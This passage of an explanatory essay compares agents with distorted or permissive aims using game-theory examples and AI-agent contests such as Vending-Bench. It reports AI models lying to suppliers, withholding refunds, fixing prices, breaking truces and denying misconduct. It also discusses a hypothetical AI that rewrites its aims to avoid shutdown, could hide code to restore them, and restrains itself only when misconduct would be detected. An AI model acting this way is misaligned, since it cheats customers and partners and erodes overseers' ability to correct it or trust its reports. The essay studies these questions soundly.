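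The two firms in Schaffer's market illustrate this. One raised its profit from 900 to 1,000 by selling 40 units, once its rival had cut back to 25. A firm that liked selling for its own sake, and acted as if each sale brought in an extra 15, would also sell 40 units, and a rival that knew of this taste would cut back to 25. If both firms had the taste, each would sell 35 units and earn only 700.

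In that market, a firm profits from a distortion that makes it more aggressive. When firms compete on price, a preference for restraint can raise a firm's profit. Suppose each of two firms sells 60 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units, which cost nothing to make. Two profit maximizers each charge 20 and earn 800. If one of them dislikes undercutting and acts as if each sale cost it 3.75, it charges 22. A rival that knows this raises its own price to 20.5, and the restrained firm earns 803.

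| Market and distorted aim | Profit maximizer earns | Firm with the distorted aim earns, if its rival knows | Same firm, if its rival doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing quantities, likes selling | 900 | 1,000 | 844 |
| Choosing prices, dislikes undercutting | 800 | 803 | 793 |

The restrained firm's rival earns even more, about 840, so whether restraint spreads depends on who competes with whom. If thousands of separate markets each have two firms, a typical firm earns 800 and the few restrained ones earn 803, so restrained firms slowly become more common. If the two firms are the only ones in the world, the restrained firm earns more than it would have otherwise but still falls behind its rival.

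The last column of the table shows the main limit on all these results. A distorted aim helps the agent because the opponent sees it and responds. If the opponent can't see it, the agent just makes worse choices. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), where agents meet in pairs and may or may not observe each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players couldn't earn more between them. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, in which neither player could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, a stable outcome must therefore be mutual cooperation when preferences are observable and mutual defection when they aren't.

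Visible aims do better here than they did for the two sales-loving firms, which ended up with 700 each. Dekel and his co-authors allow every possible preference, including a preference for cooperating only with one's own kind. Firms of that sort could hold back with each other, earn more than 700 and spread. (Their customers would pay for it, since the outcome is efficient only for the players.)

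### An AI that rewrites its aims

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI able to change its own utility function, the measure of what it wants, could have good reason to do so. They imagine an AI that cares only about paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would know that it had no reason to keep its word once it became strong. So it rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips. This serves its original aim, because it would make no paperclips if they switched it off.

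An AI would usually change its aims only if it expected to do better by its old aims, cared how others treated it, and others could see at least part of the new aims. An AI that quickly became far stronger than everyone else would therefore leave its aims alone. Others might see the new aims if the AI showed them its code, or if a program that all sides trusted examined the code and reported only the utility function.

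An AI that can rewrite itself also gives others a new reason for distrust, because it would gain most by only seeming to change. It might hide something like a computer virus near its code that later restores its old aims, and the reformed AI would then have to use resources searching for it. Miller and colleagues add that reputation means less for such an AI. If it breaks a promise in public, it can repair the damage by visibly rewriting itself to be honest, so it has less to lose by cheating and others have less reason to rely on its record.

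Binding oneself isn't always an advantage, however. In one of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that everyone knows can't lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If everyone knows the AI may lie, the attacker can't tell and only raids the fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. The AI that can't lie then loses 50 on average, and the AI that may lie loses 10. The AI that can't lie would do better only if destruction were less than twice as bad as a raid.

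Their most drastic prediction concerns a world in which many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, being slightly weaker than one's neighbours is fatal, and the AIs don't coordinate to ease the pressure. Others will prefer an ally whose aims give 51 per cent of their weight to not betraying friends over one whose aims give it 50 per cent. Each AI therefore gives up a little more of what it originally wanted, until the survivors care about almost nothing except influencing each other. They might keep their promises scrupulously, since being trustworthy helps to win allies, but competition would have left them no latitude to pursue projects of their own.

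Competition needn't make all AIs alike. If an aggressive AI does best against a passive one, but two aggressive AIs waste their resources fighting, Miller and colleagues expect some of each to survive, as in the hawk-dove game. They offer stories and small games but don't estimate how likely any of this is. Their argument depends on AIs being able to read each other's aims, which looks difficult with today's language models because they contain no explicit statement of their aims. An agent's behaviour also depends on its owner's instructions, which the other side in a negotiation usually can't see.

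### What latitude alone is worth

Most of these results favour agents that are bound to act in a certain way. The constrained maximizer can't take the extra gain, and the person with a conscience can't cheat comfortably. Even the retaliator is bound in a way, because in the original game it fights back at an average loss of 10 when it could give way and lose nothing. An agent that is merely permitted to hold back or to fight isn't bound to do either.

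Such an agent can still defend itself when it would lose less by fighting back than by giving way. If it would lose 40 by giving way and 10 by fighting back, fighting saves it 30. The attacker ends up with −10 instead of 20, a loss of 30, which is well within the limit of 300 that Scheffler's prerogative allows when M = 10. But if the agent would lose nothing by giving way, fighting back only hurts both sides. The prerogative then doesn't permit it unless the fight would deter later attacks, because the agent has no loss of its own to weigh against the attacker's. An attacker that knows this can take many small prizes without a fight. A resource maximizer has the same weakness, which is why Miller and colleagues think an AI might give itself a taste for revenge, even when revenge leaves it with fewer resources.

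Promises are harder to make credible. Suppose each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if they reach no agreement, and if one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a permissive agent breaks its promise after its partner has held back, it gains 2 and the partner loses 4. With M = 10 it may do this, because the partner's loss can be up to 10 times the agent's gain, or 20. With M below 2 it may not, so a narrow enough prerogative works almost like a commitment in this game. An impartial maximizer would keep its promise if only the two of them mattered, because the total would be 8 instead of 6, but it would break the promise if its extra 2 did enough good elsewhere.

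Suppose other agents know that a permissive agent keeps such promises nine times out of ten. A partner can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from dealing with it, which is more than the 2 it would get without a deal, so the deal is worth making. But the partner can expect 4 from an agent that never breaks its word, so it will go there first. To compete, the permissive agent has to offer about 0.4 extra per deal. Its promise is worth less than a binding one but more than a resource maximizer's, which is worth nothing in a single deal that nobody can enforce.

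A permissive agent can also bind itself by adopting a strict rule to keep its agreements. It would then have the benefits of a constraint where trust matters and stay free in everything it hasn't promised. Others may come to expect agents to bind themselves this way. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that everyone would recognize and that would compel you to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial. If such a spell existed, refusing to cast it would suggest you had something to hide. Similarly, an AI agent that could make its promises binding but chose not to might have to explain why.

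Latitude can also hurt an agent that never breaks a promise, because the agent may settle for too little. Gauthier thought that a rational agent would accept only agreements that gave it at least a fair share. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) explains why this is hard to sustain, following an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman. Suppose fair cooperation among three agents is worth 5 to each, but one of them demands most of the gains. A strict agent works only with the remaining partner and gets 2, while an easy-going agent works with both and gets 3.

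Being easy-going never does worse here than being strict, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. But if both partners are easy-going, the greedy agent gets 6 and they get 3 each. If both had been strict, the greedy agent would have got nothing and had a reason to become fair. Strict agents give up gains to deter greed, and easy-going agents benefit from that deterrence, just as doves live safely among retaliators.

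Koons's remedy is for strict agents to refuse to deal with easy-going ones as well. In his revised game, an agent that turns easy-going among strict partners sees its payoff drop from 5 to 0, so the fair arrangement holds. An arrangement of two greedy agents and one that submits to them is also stable. A permissive agent content with a small share would be shut out of the fair arrangement even though it had never cheated anyone.

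Strictness also hurts agents when they disagree about what is fair, and Koons notes that there are infinitely many possible definitions of fairness. If two agents have 100 to divide and one insists on at least 60 while the other insists on half, they get nothing. A permissive agent could accept the 40 and be better off, but the next agent it meets may have heard about this and insist on 70.

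## Contests between AI agents in simulated businesses and games

The payoffs in models of hawks, doves and constrained maximizers are invented. Since 2025, researchers have also set agents built on language models against each other and recorded which did better. These contests are small and artificial, but they give some idea of how honesty or ruthlessness affects an actual AI agent's results. All the agents were told to maximize a score or a bank balance, so the contests test the effects of constraints such as honesty, but not of permission not to maximize.

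### A year with a vending machine

The best known of these contests comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a language model ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and models lost track of what they were doing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot what it had ordered or got stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

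The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may arrive late, and a good supplier may go out of business. The model's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance at the end of the year, which is its score. The model is therefore a resource maximizer with a deadline. Its reputation with suppliers has no value to it on the last day, so cheating them in the final weeks has no later consequences for it.

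In the solo test, the model deals only with simulated suppliers and customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, they know their rivals are AIs but see only human pseudonyms. They can complain to management, but every complaint gets the same automatic reply and leads to no action.

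Only the Arena has agents compete against each other. The solo test measures how much money a model can make without competitors, and a model can do well on it but badly in the Arena.

### Who won in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a solo record early in the year, averaging just over $8,000 across five runs. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by lying. According to Claude World, a site that covers Anthropic's models, it told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also been buying from others. It got a 40 per cent discount and placed only one more order with that supplier. It also withheld refunds from customers, and at the end of the simulated year it listed withholding refunds among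 its successful strategies.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism also reports that the model steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that were running out of stock.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, raised the solo record to $10,937. It then lost in the Arena to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which behaved much better. Andon Labs reported that both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers, while the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. However, GPT-5.5 joined price cartels, which raised prices for customers.

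Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, seemed to show the opposite. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", found none of the lying and power-seeking of the earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than they had. It earned much less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

Claude Fable 5 went back to deception in June. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but this time GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both and also made less money than Opus 4.7 in the solo test.

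Claude Opus 5 followed in July and took the solo record with $11,182. In the Arena, it came second to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200. These balances come from TechFeed's summary of another outlet's article. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

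Claude Opus 5 made the most money when it had no AI competitors and came second when it had two, but some press reports merged the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the $11,182 as the result of "competitive vending machine operation", and the article that TechFeed summarized had a headline about Opus 5 colluding with rival agents to win. Readers could easily conclude that Opus 5, the least scrupulous agent, had beaten the others.

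Later models have overtaken it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the solo table with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three more models, each run six times alone and then together in four Arena games. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

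| Arena contest | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 ahead | GPT-5.5 paid refunds and quoted real prices but joined cartels; Opus 4.7 paid no refunds and invented quotes |
| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 behind both | Opus 4.8 fixed prices but did not deceive |
| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | Fable 5 last | Only Fable 5 proposed cartels; Opus 4.8 accepted; GPT-5.5 refused |
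| GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 truces and invented quotes; Sol paid far more in refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 | No collusion; all three deceived suppliers |

### Whether honesty made the difference

OpenAI's model beat Anthropic's newest one in all five contests in the table, including the last, in which OpenAI's model kept goods it hadn't paid for. The first and fourth contests therefore don't show that honest agents win. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's models were better at running a vending machine in competition. Their conduct may have helped or hurt them a little, but that effect can't be separated from skill by comparing different models.

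The refunds give a rough idea of what one scruple costs an agent. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If both figures cover the same runs, Sol gave up about $109 a run, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance, and still won by about $400. An agent that pays what it owes can therefore win if it is slightly better at the rest of the job. The refunds probably brought Sol no benefit, because Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring the requests had no clear penalty. Outside the simulation, customers who never got their money back might stop buying.

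Lies to suppliers could be worth far more, since a 40 per cent discount applies to every can in the order. This may partly explain why Opus 4.8 did so badly. Opus 4.7, which invented quotes, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices, so a bargainer can do well without lying.

Most of the other failures that Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8 have little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty. In the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke much higher than its competitors did and didn't lower the price when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in each run.

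Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs told it to reason less before each step, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text, so it filled its working memory more often and had to replace its records with summaries more than twice as often. However, in the original Vending-Bench, Petersson found no clear link between a model's breakdowns and the moment its memory filled up. A post on X, which Backlist reproduces, proposes another cause, Opus 4.8's weakness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic describes in its documentation for the model.

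Gullibility and honesty are different traits, although training could conceivably link them if a model that learns not to deceive also learns to expect honesty from others. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 was also gullible. It paid one supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. If Opus 4.8 had lost money mainly because it wouldn't lie, a model that did lie would probably recover most of that money. Fable 5 returned to lying but still made less than Opus 4.7.

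### Cartels, truces and small numbers

Price-fixing complicates any ranking of the models by conduct. Competitors in a cartel restrain themselves at their customers' expense, as the two restrained firms did when they raised their prices in the earlier example. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, which is a serious fault in a partner, but when a truce is an agreement to keep prices high, breaking it benefits customers. An agent that never fixed prices would have no such truce to break. Counting broken agreements therefore makes an agent that joins cartels and cheats on them look worse than one that joins and stays loyal, although the loyal agent may harm customers more.

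Breaking truces didn't clearly help, either. If Opus 5 had been playing Gauthier's game, its rivals would have learned to recognize it and shut it out. Here, they could learn from a broken promise within a game, since a simulated year gave them plenty of time to react. But pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine, so a model's bad reputation doesn't carry over to the next game.

The small number of runs limits the conclusions that can be drawn. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games, but if three equally good players met in four games, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three. Sol's average was also more than $2,400 above the others', which is better evidence. In separate business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that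 large would occur about one time in ten. On the solo leaderboard, Opus 5 ranks first among the Claude models, but its average is only $245 above Opus 4.7's, and the leaderboard gives a margin of $2,094 around Opus 5's average.

Competition also cost every model money, though not equally.

| Model | Solo average | Arena average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 23% |
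| Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |

Some of the drop in income must come from sharing customers, and some from price wars. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by over $1,500 when each played alone but fell behind it when they competed. Much of what worked for Opus 5 alone stopped working against other capable agents. Opus 5.5 kept more of its solo income than any of the others but still finished far behind GPT-6 Sol, so a small drop does not show that an agent won.

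### Scruples that depend on the setting

The models often reasoned as if they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. In one run, Opus 4.8 decided to fix prices because competitors were allowed to message each other. In another, it declined because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down unethical actions out of fear of the consequences, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had often given ethical reasons.

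A model that refuses to collude because somebody might notice resembles the agent of Hendrycks's second company, which is instructed to avoid getting caught. Such a model has no moral constraint against colluding and should do so whenever it thinks it is unobserved. Fable 5 partly fits this description. It lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm the act does, and suspects that training rewards such behaviour.

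Some people think the "whatever it takes" instruction makes these tests unfair. An honest person can bluff at poker because everyone at the table has agreed to it, and a model might likewise treat lying as acceptable in a vending contest it has identified as a simulation. The comparison is imperfect because nobody told the models that deceit was part of the game. Whichever view is right, a model's honesty or dishonesty with a simulated wholesaler might not carry over to a real one, when real money is at stake.

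Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* may eventually offer better evidence, because it has AIs invent businesses and run them for profit in the real world. Its early entries included a same-day funeral programme printing business that had made two sales and lost $503. Results like these can't yet show whether honest businesses do better than dishonest ones.

An older benchmark measured more directly how avoiding harm affects an agent's score. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which an agent scores points by reaching goals and may lie, steal or seek power on the way. The researchers labelled the harmful choices so they could compare an agent's points with the harm it did. They found some tension between the two, but they could steer language-model agents towards less harmful choices,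 and they concluded that an agent can be both competent and moral. Comparing agents that differ only in their instructions rules out differences in skill as an explanation, which the Vending-Bench contests can't do. But MACHIAVELLI's agents had no competitors, so losing a few points never put an agent behind a rival.

### Tournaments in which winners multiply

Neither test includes selection. Every Arena game starts at $500, regardless of how the last one ended. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, added selection by running evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played alongside classic fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always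 defects. After each phase, the types that scored well got more copies in the next phase, and those that scored badly got fewer or died out.

Each game had a fixed chance of ending after every round. This chance varied between tournaments, and it affects the best way to play. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, a player that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, while one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that.

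| Chance of ending after each round | Average number of rounds | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

Cooperation and defection score equally when the game has a one-half chance of ending after each round. When the chance is higher, the game usually ends before a defector can be punished for its first move, so cooperation scores worse than defection even against opponents that retaliate.

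The language models did well overall, and some increased their numbers. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a distinct style for each company's models. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, retaliated against defectors and defected more as the expected game got shorter. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which did little harm in long games but was disastrous in short, hostile ones. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving and would return to cooperation even after being exploited. The models wrote nearly 32,000 short explanations of their moves, and in many of them they discussed how long the game was likely to last and what the opponent was probably doing.

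This result is the best experimental support for the selection argument, since agents that kept cooperating in a short, hostile game left fewer copies than agents that didn't. But it supports the argument only for agents that fail to adapt. The rules allowed OpenAI's models to defect once the game got short, but they kept cooperating. An agent permitted not to maximize would also have been allowed to defect if it noticed how short the game was.

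The competitive styles of each company's models don't seem to last. The models in these tournaments are now several generations old. In 2025, OpenAI's models were the trusting ones that lost, but in 2026 they beat Anthropic's newest model in every Arena contest in the table, sometimes while behaving better than it did and once while taking goods without paying. The way to predict how the next model will compete is to test that model.

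### An experiment that would test latitude

None of these contests included an agent that was permitted not to maximize. Every agent was prompted to maximize, so one that passed up a gain was either making a mistake or following a constraint.

An agent with latitude but no constraints could have done much of what Opus 4.6 reportedly did. Suppose an agent owes a customer $2 for a stale sandwich and keeps the money. Paying would cost the agent as much as not paying costs the customer, so Scheffler's prerogative permits keeping the money if the agent may give its own losses at least as much weight as the customer's. The same is true of a lie that moves $50 from a supplier to the agent, as long as nobody else is worse off. GPT-5.5 had something more like a rule about refunds and quotes than like latitude, and Opus 4.7 lacked it.

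A test of latitude would use one model in four versions, so that skill stays the same.

| | May deceive | Must not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Must maximize its balance | Version A | Version B |
| May do less than maximize | Version C | Version D |

The owner of versions C and D would tell them to keep the business running and otherwise leave them free. They could reinvest everything, or they could cut prices for customers, give stock to a school, close for a week or let a struggling rival keep its market share. Comparing A with C, and B with D, would show how much this freedom weakens an agent's ability to compete, and comparing A with B, and C with D, would show how much the constraint does.

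The researchers would first have to check whether C and D use their freedom not to maximize. A model that has learned in training to chase scores might ignore the permission and play exactly like A, in which case its results wouldn't show how much an agent loses by using that freedom. One remedy is to give C and D a project, such as supplying the school, that they can fund from their earnings but that adds nothing to their score.

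The vending machine game would also have to change. One machine can sell only so many drinks a day, so once an agent can pay for its stock, extra cash earns nothing. The agent could give that cash away every week without slowing its growth. The selection argument depends on reinvestment, so agents would need something to invest in, such as more machines or better sites. Balances would have to carry over from year to year, and the game should end at a random date, as in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, so that no agent can plan to cheat in the last week. After each simulated year, the owners could replace weak agents with copies of strong ones.

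In some games, the researchers could then add a rival that expands as fast as it can and see whether C and D stop holding back, how soon they notice the rival, and whether they ever start holding back again. The researchers should report each version's share of the total separately from the amount it holds, because a permissive agent could lose share while still growing. Some games should let the agents see which version their opponents are, since Gauthier's argument and the results on visible aims depend on that.

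Such an experiment needs far more than five runs. Suppose balances average $10,000 and typically vary by $1,300 from run to run, roughly the size of the margins on Andon Labs' leaderboard. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would then need about 110 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 5 per cent difference between the two, and about 2,700 of each to detect a 1 per cent difference. One run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, so even testing for a 5 per cent difference would use 13 to 22 billion. Longer games would help, because a steady difference in growth adds up faster than the luck of individual years. Over ten simulated years, the same comparison might need only a tenth as many games, although each game would be ten times as long.

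## How latitude can wear away without a rule being broken

Suppose researchers ran that experiment for fifty simulated years, and versions C and D, which are free not to maximize, gave less and less stock to the school until they gave none. No agent would have done anything wrong, because latitude never requires an agent to hold back. Selection can remove the habit of holding back even while agents are still permitted to do so.

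A constraint against lying can also wear away, since competition may favour agents that lie. But each lie is a violation, and someone can find it by comparing what the agent told a supplier with what it knew, then ask the owner to act. An agent that stops passing up gains breaks no rule, so it leaves no such evidence. Its owner could compare this year's record with earlier ones, but fewer gifts to the school might just mean that business was bad.

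### One moral code, different habits

Suppose all the agents in a population accept the same moral code, which permits them to decline gains. They start with equal resources and differ only in how often they use this permission. A fifth never use it and grow by 10 per cent a year, while a fifth always use it and grow by 6 per cent. The other three-fifths use it on a quarter, a half or three-quarters of occasions and grow by 9, 8 or 7 per cent respectively. The table weights each agent by its resources, because richer agents handle more business.

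| Year | Occasions on which agents hold back | Violations if the code permits holding back | Violations if the code requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None | 50% |
| 10 | 45% | None | 55% |
| 50 | 29% | None | 71% |
| 100 | 15% | None | 85% |
| 250 | 3% | None | 97% |

In year 250, every agent still accepts the permissive code and has never broken it. No agent has changed its habits, so a complete history of each one would show nothing unusual. The average fell because the agents that hold back least grew fastest. If competition eased then, every agent would be free to hold back, but about 90 per cent of all resources would belong to agents that never do.

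*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with real language models. Each run had twenty agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful survivor's. The agents never learned how the market paid them, got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

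In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, a wrong answer cost nothing, but each token an agent produced cost 1 unit. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent, while average token use fell from 309 to 160. In a control version, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise could be chance, but accuracy didn't fall, so rewording the prompts doesn't explain the fall in the second market.

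The second market allowed wrong answers, and every agent submitted an answer in every round. Careful work was optional, and the agents that skipped it survived. The market charged for tokens rather than accuracy, and agents that used fewer tokens made more mistakes. Latitude might disappear in the same indirect way. An agent that stops to consider whether to take a gain uses more tokens than one that just takes it, so a market that charges for tokens could eliminate agents that sometimes decline gains, even if declining cost nothing.

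The losses were also hard to reverse. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent, which never happened in the control. The more careful lineages had died out, so if the market had started to reward accuracy again, recovery would have depended on chance rewordings. But selection in this experiment was harsh. An agent that started with 1,000 units and used 309 tokens a round went bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents that lose only a point or two of growth by holding back would disappear far more slowly.

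### An agent that reasons its way out

A single agent might also reason its way into maximizing. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) imagines a satisficer that can rewrite its own code and wants the expected number of paperclips, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, to be at least 9. It is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A maximizer would always choose the act with the highest expected number of paperclips, so if the satisficer has a plan for reaching 9, a maximizer could carry out the same plan or a better one. If that plan is complicated but rewriting itself is easy, the easiest way to reach the target is to become a maximizer.

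Armstrong allows an exception for worlds where others penalize maximizers. One commenter asked why an agent that already expects to reach its target would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not.

Another reader supplied an example in which it doesn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because that meets her target, so she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the show.

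Sally can't refuse anything that is good enough, but an agent with moral latitude is free to refuse the 9. It only needs to plan to refuse, as another commenter pointed out about satisficers that choose whole strategies instead of single moves. However, an agent that follows this plan also behaves like a maximizer for the length of the show. If Sally becomes a maximizer for the show, she has no reason to change back afterwards, because being one permanently meets her target just as well.

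Other commenters thought Armstrong had described the wrong agent. His satisficer would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A more natural satisficer would give no weight to paperclips beyond the ninth, so it would rather have nine for certain and would lose by becoming a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered a similar suggestion by saying that such an agent already maximizes a capped quantity, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. That seems right, but the difference still matters in a competition, because an agent with a cap has no use for a hundredth paperclip. As Armstrong notes, though, it might go on counting its paperclips to be sure there are nine.

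Six years later, Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, explained why a satisficer can become a maximizer but not the reverse. Let E(U) be the expected value of whatever the agents care about, such as paperclips. A maximizer picks policy p over policy q when

E(U | p) > E(U | q).

A satisficer with cutoff c scores a policy 1 if its expected value is at least c, and 0 otherwise. If policy p has a higher expected value than policy q, its score can't be lower than q's, so a satisficer that may pick q may also pick p. If the cutoff is 9 and three policies have expected values of 9, 12 and 20, the satisficer may pick any of them, but a maximizer must pick the one worth 20. A satisficer can therefore turn into a maximizer without making a choice that its own standard rules out.

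Moral latitude can wear away in the same way, because the best act is always permitted. Scheffler's prerogative would also seldom stop an agent in ordinary trade from coming to take every gain for itself, for the same reason it permits keeping the $2 owed for a stale sandwich.

Armstrong wanted an agent that wouldn't drift like this, so he considered one that must keep its expected value within a range, say between 4 and 6. In his example, there are three options worth 0, 5 and 10, and chance removes one before the agent chooses. If the agent settles in advance on a fixed choice from each pair, it can stay within the range only if its choices form a cycle, such as taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. No maximizer of U would choose this way, so the agent can't become one and still meet its standard.

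An upper limit turns latitude into a constraint, because exceeding the limit would be a violation. But the agent can stay within it in unintended ways. If its expected value must be between 0.8 and 1, it can follow an extreme plan with a 90 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring nothing, for an expected value of 0.9. It can also avoid learning things. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that wants to stay between 40 and 60 per cent sure of something has reason not to watch a video that would settle the question. In the comments, he called the design highly unstable.

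These arguments are about agents that have exact numerical targets and can rewrite themselves, and nobody has tested the arguments on deployed systems. One comment on the 2011 post does apply to language models, though. A satisficer isn't well defined until somebody specifies how it chooses between two options that are both good enough. An agent with moral latitude needs a tie-breaker for the same reason, and a language model gets much of its tie-breaker from training.

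### Training on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tested what happens to a model that learns from its competitive results. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated settings. In sales, a model wrote a pitch for a real Amazon electronics product; in elections, a short campaign speech based on a real candidate's biography; and on social media, a post about a news article. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

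OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty simulated people, each with a short biography. Some were film characters. They read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of both messages.

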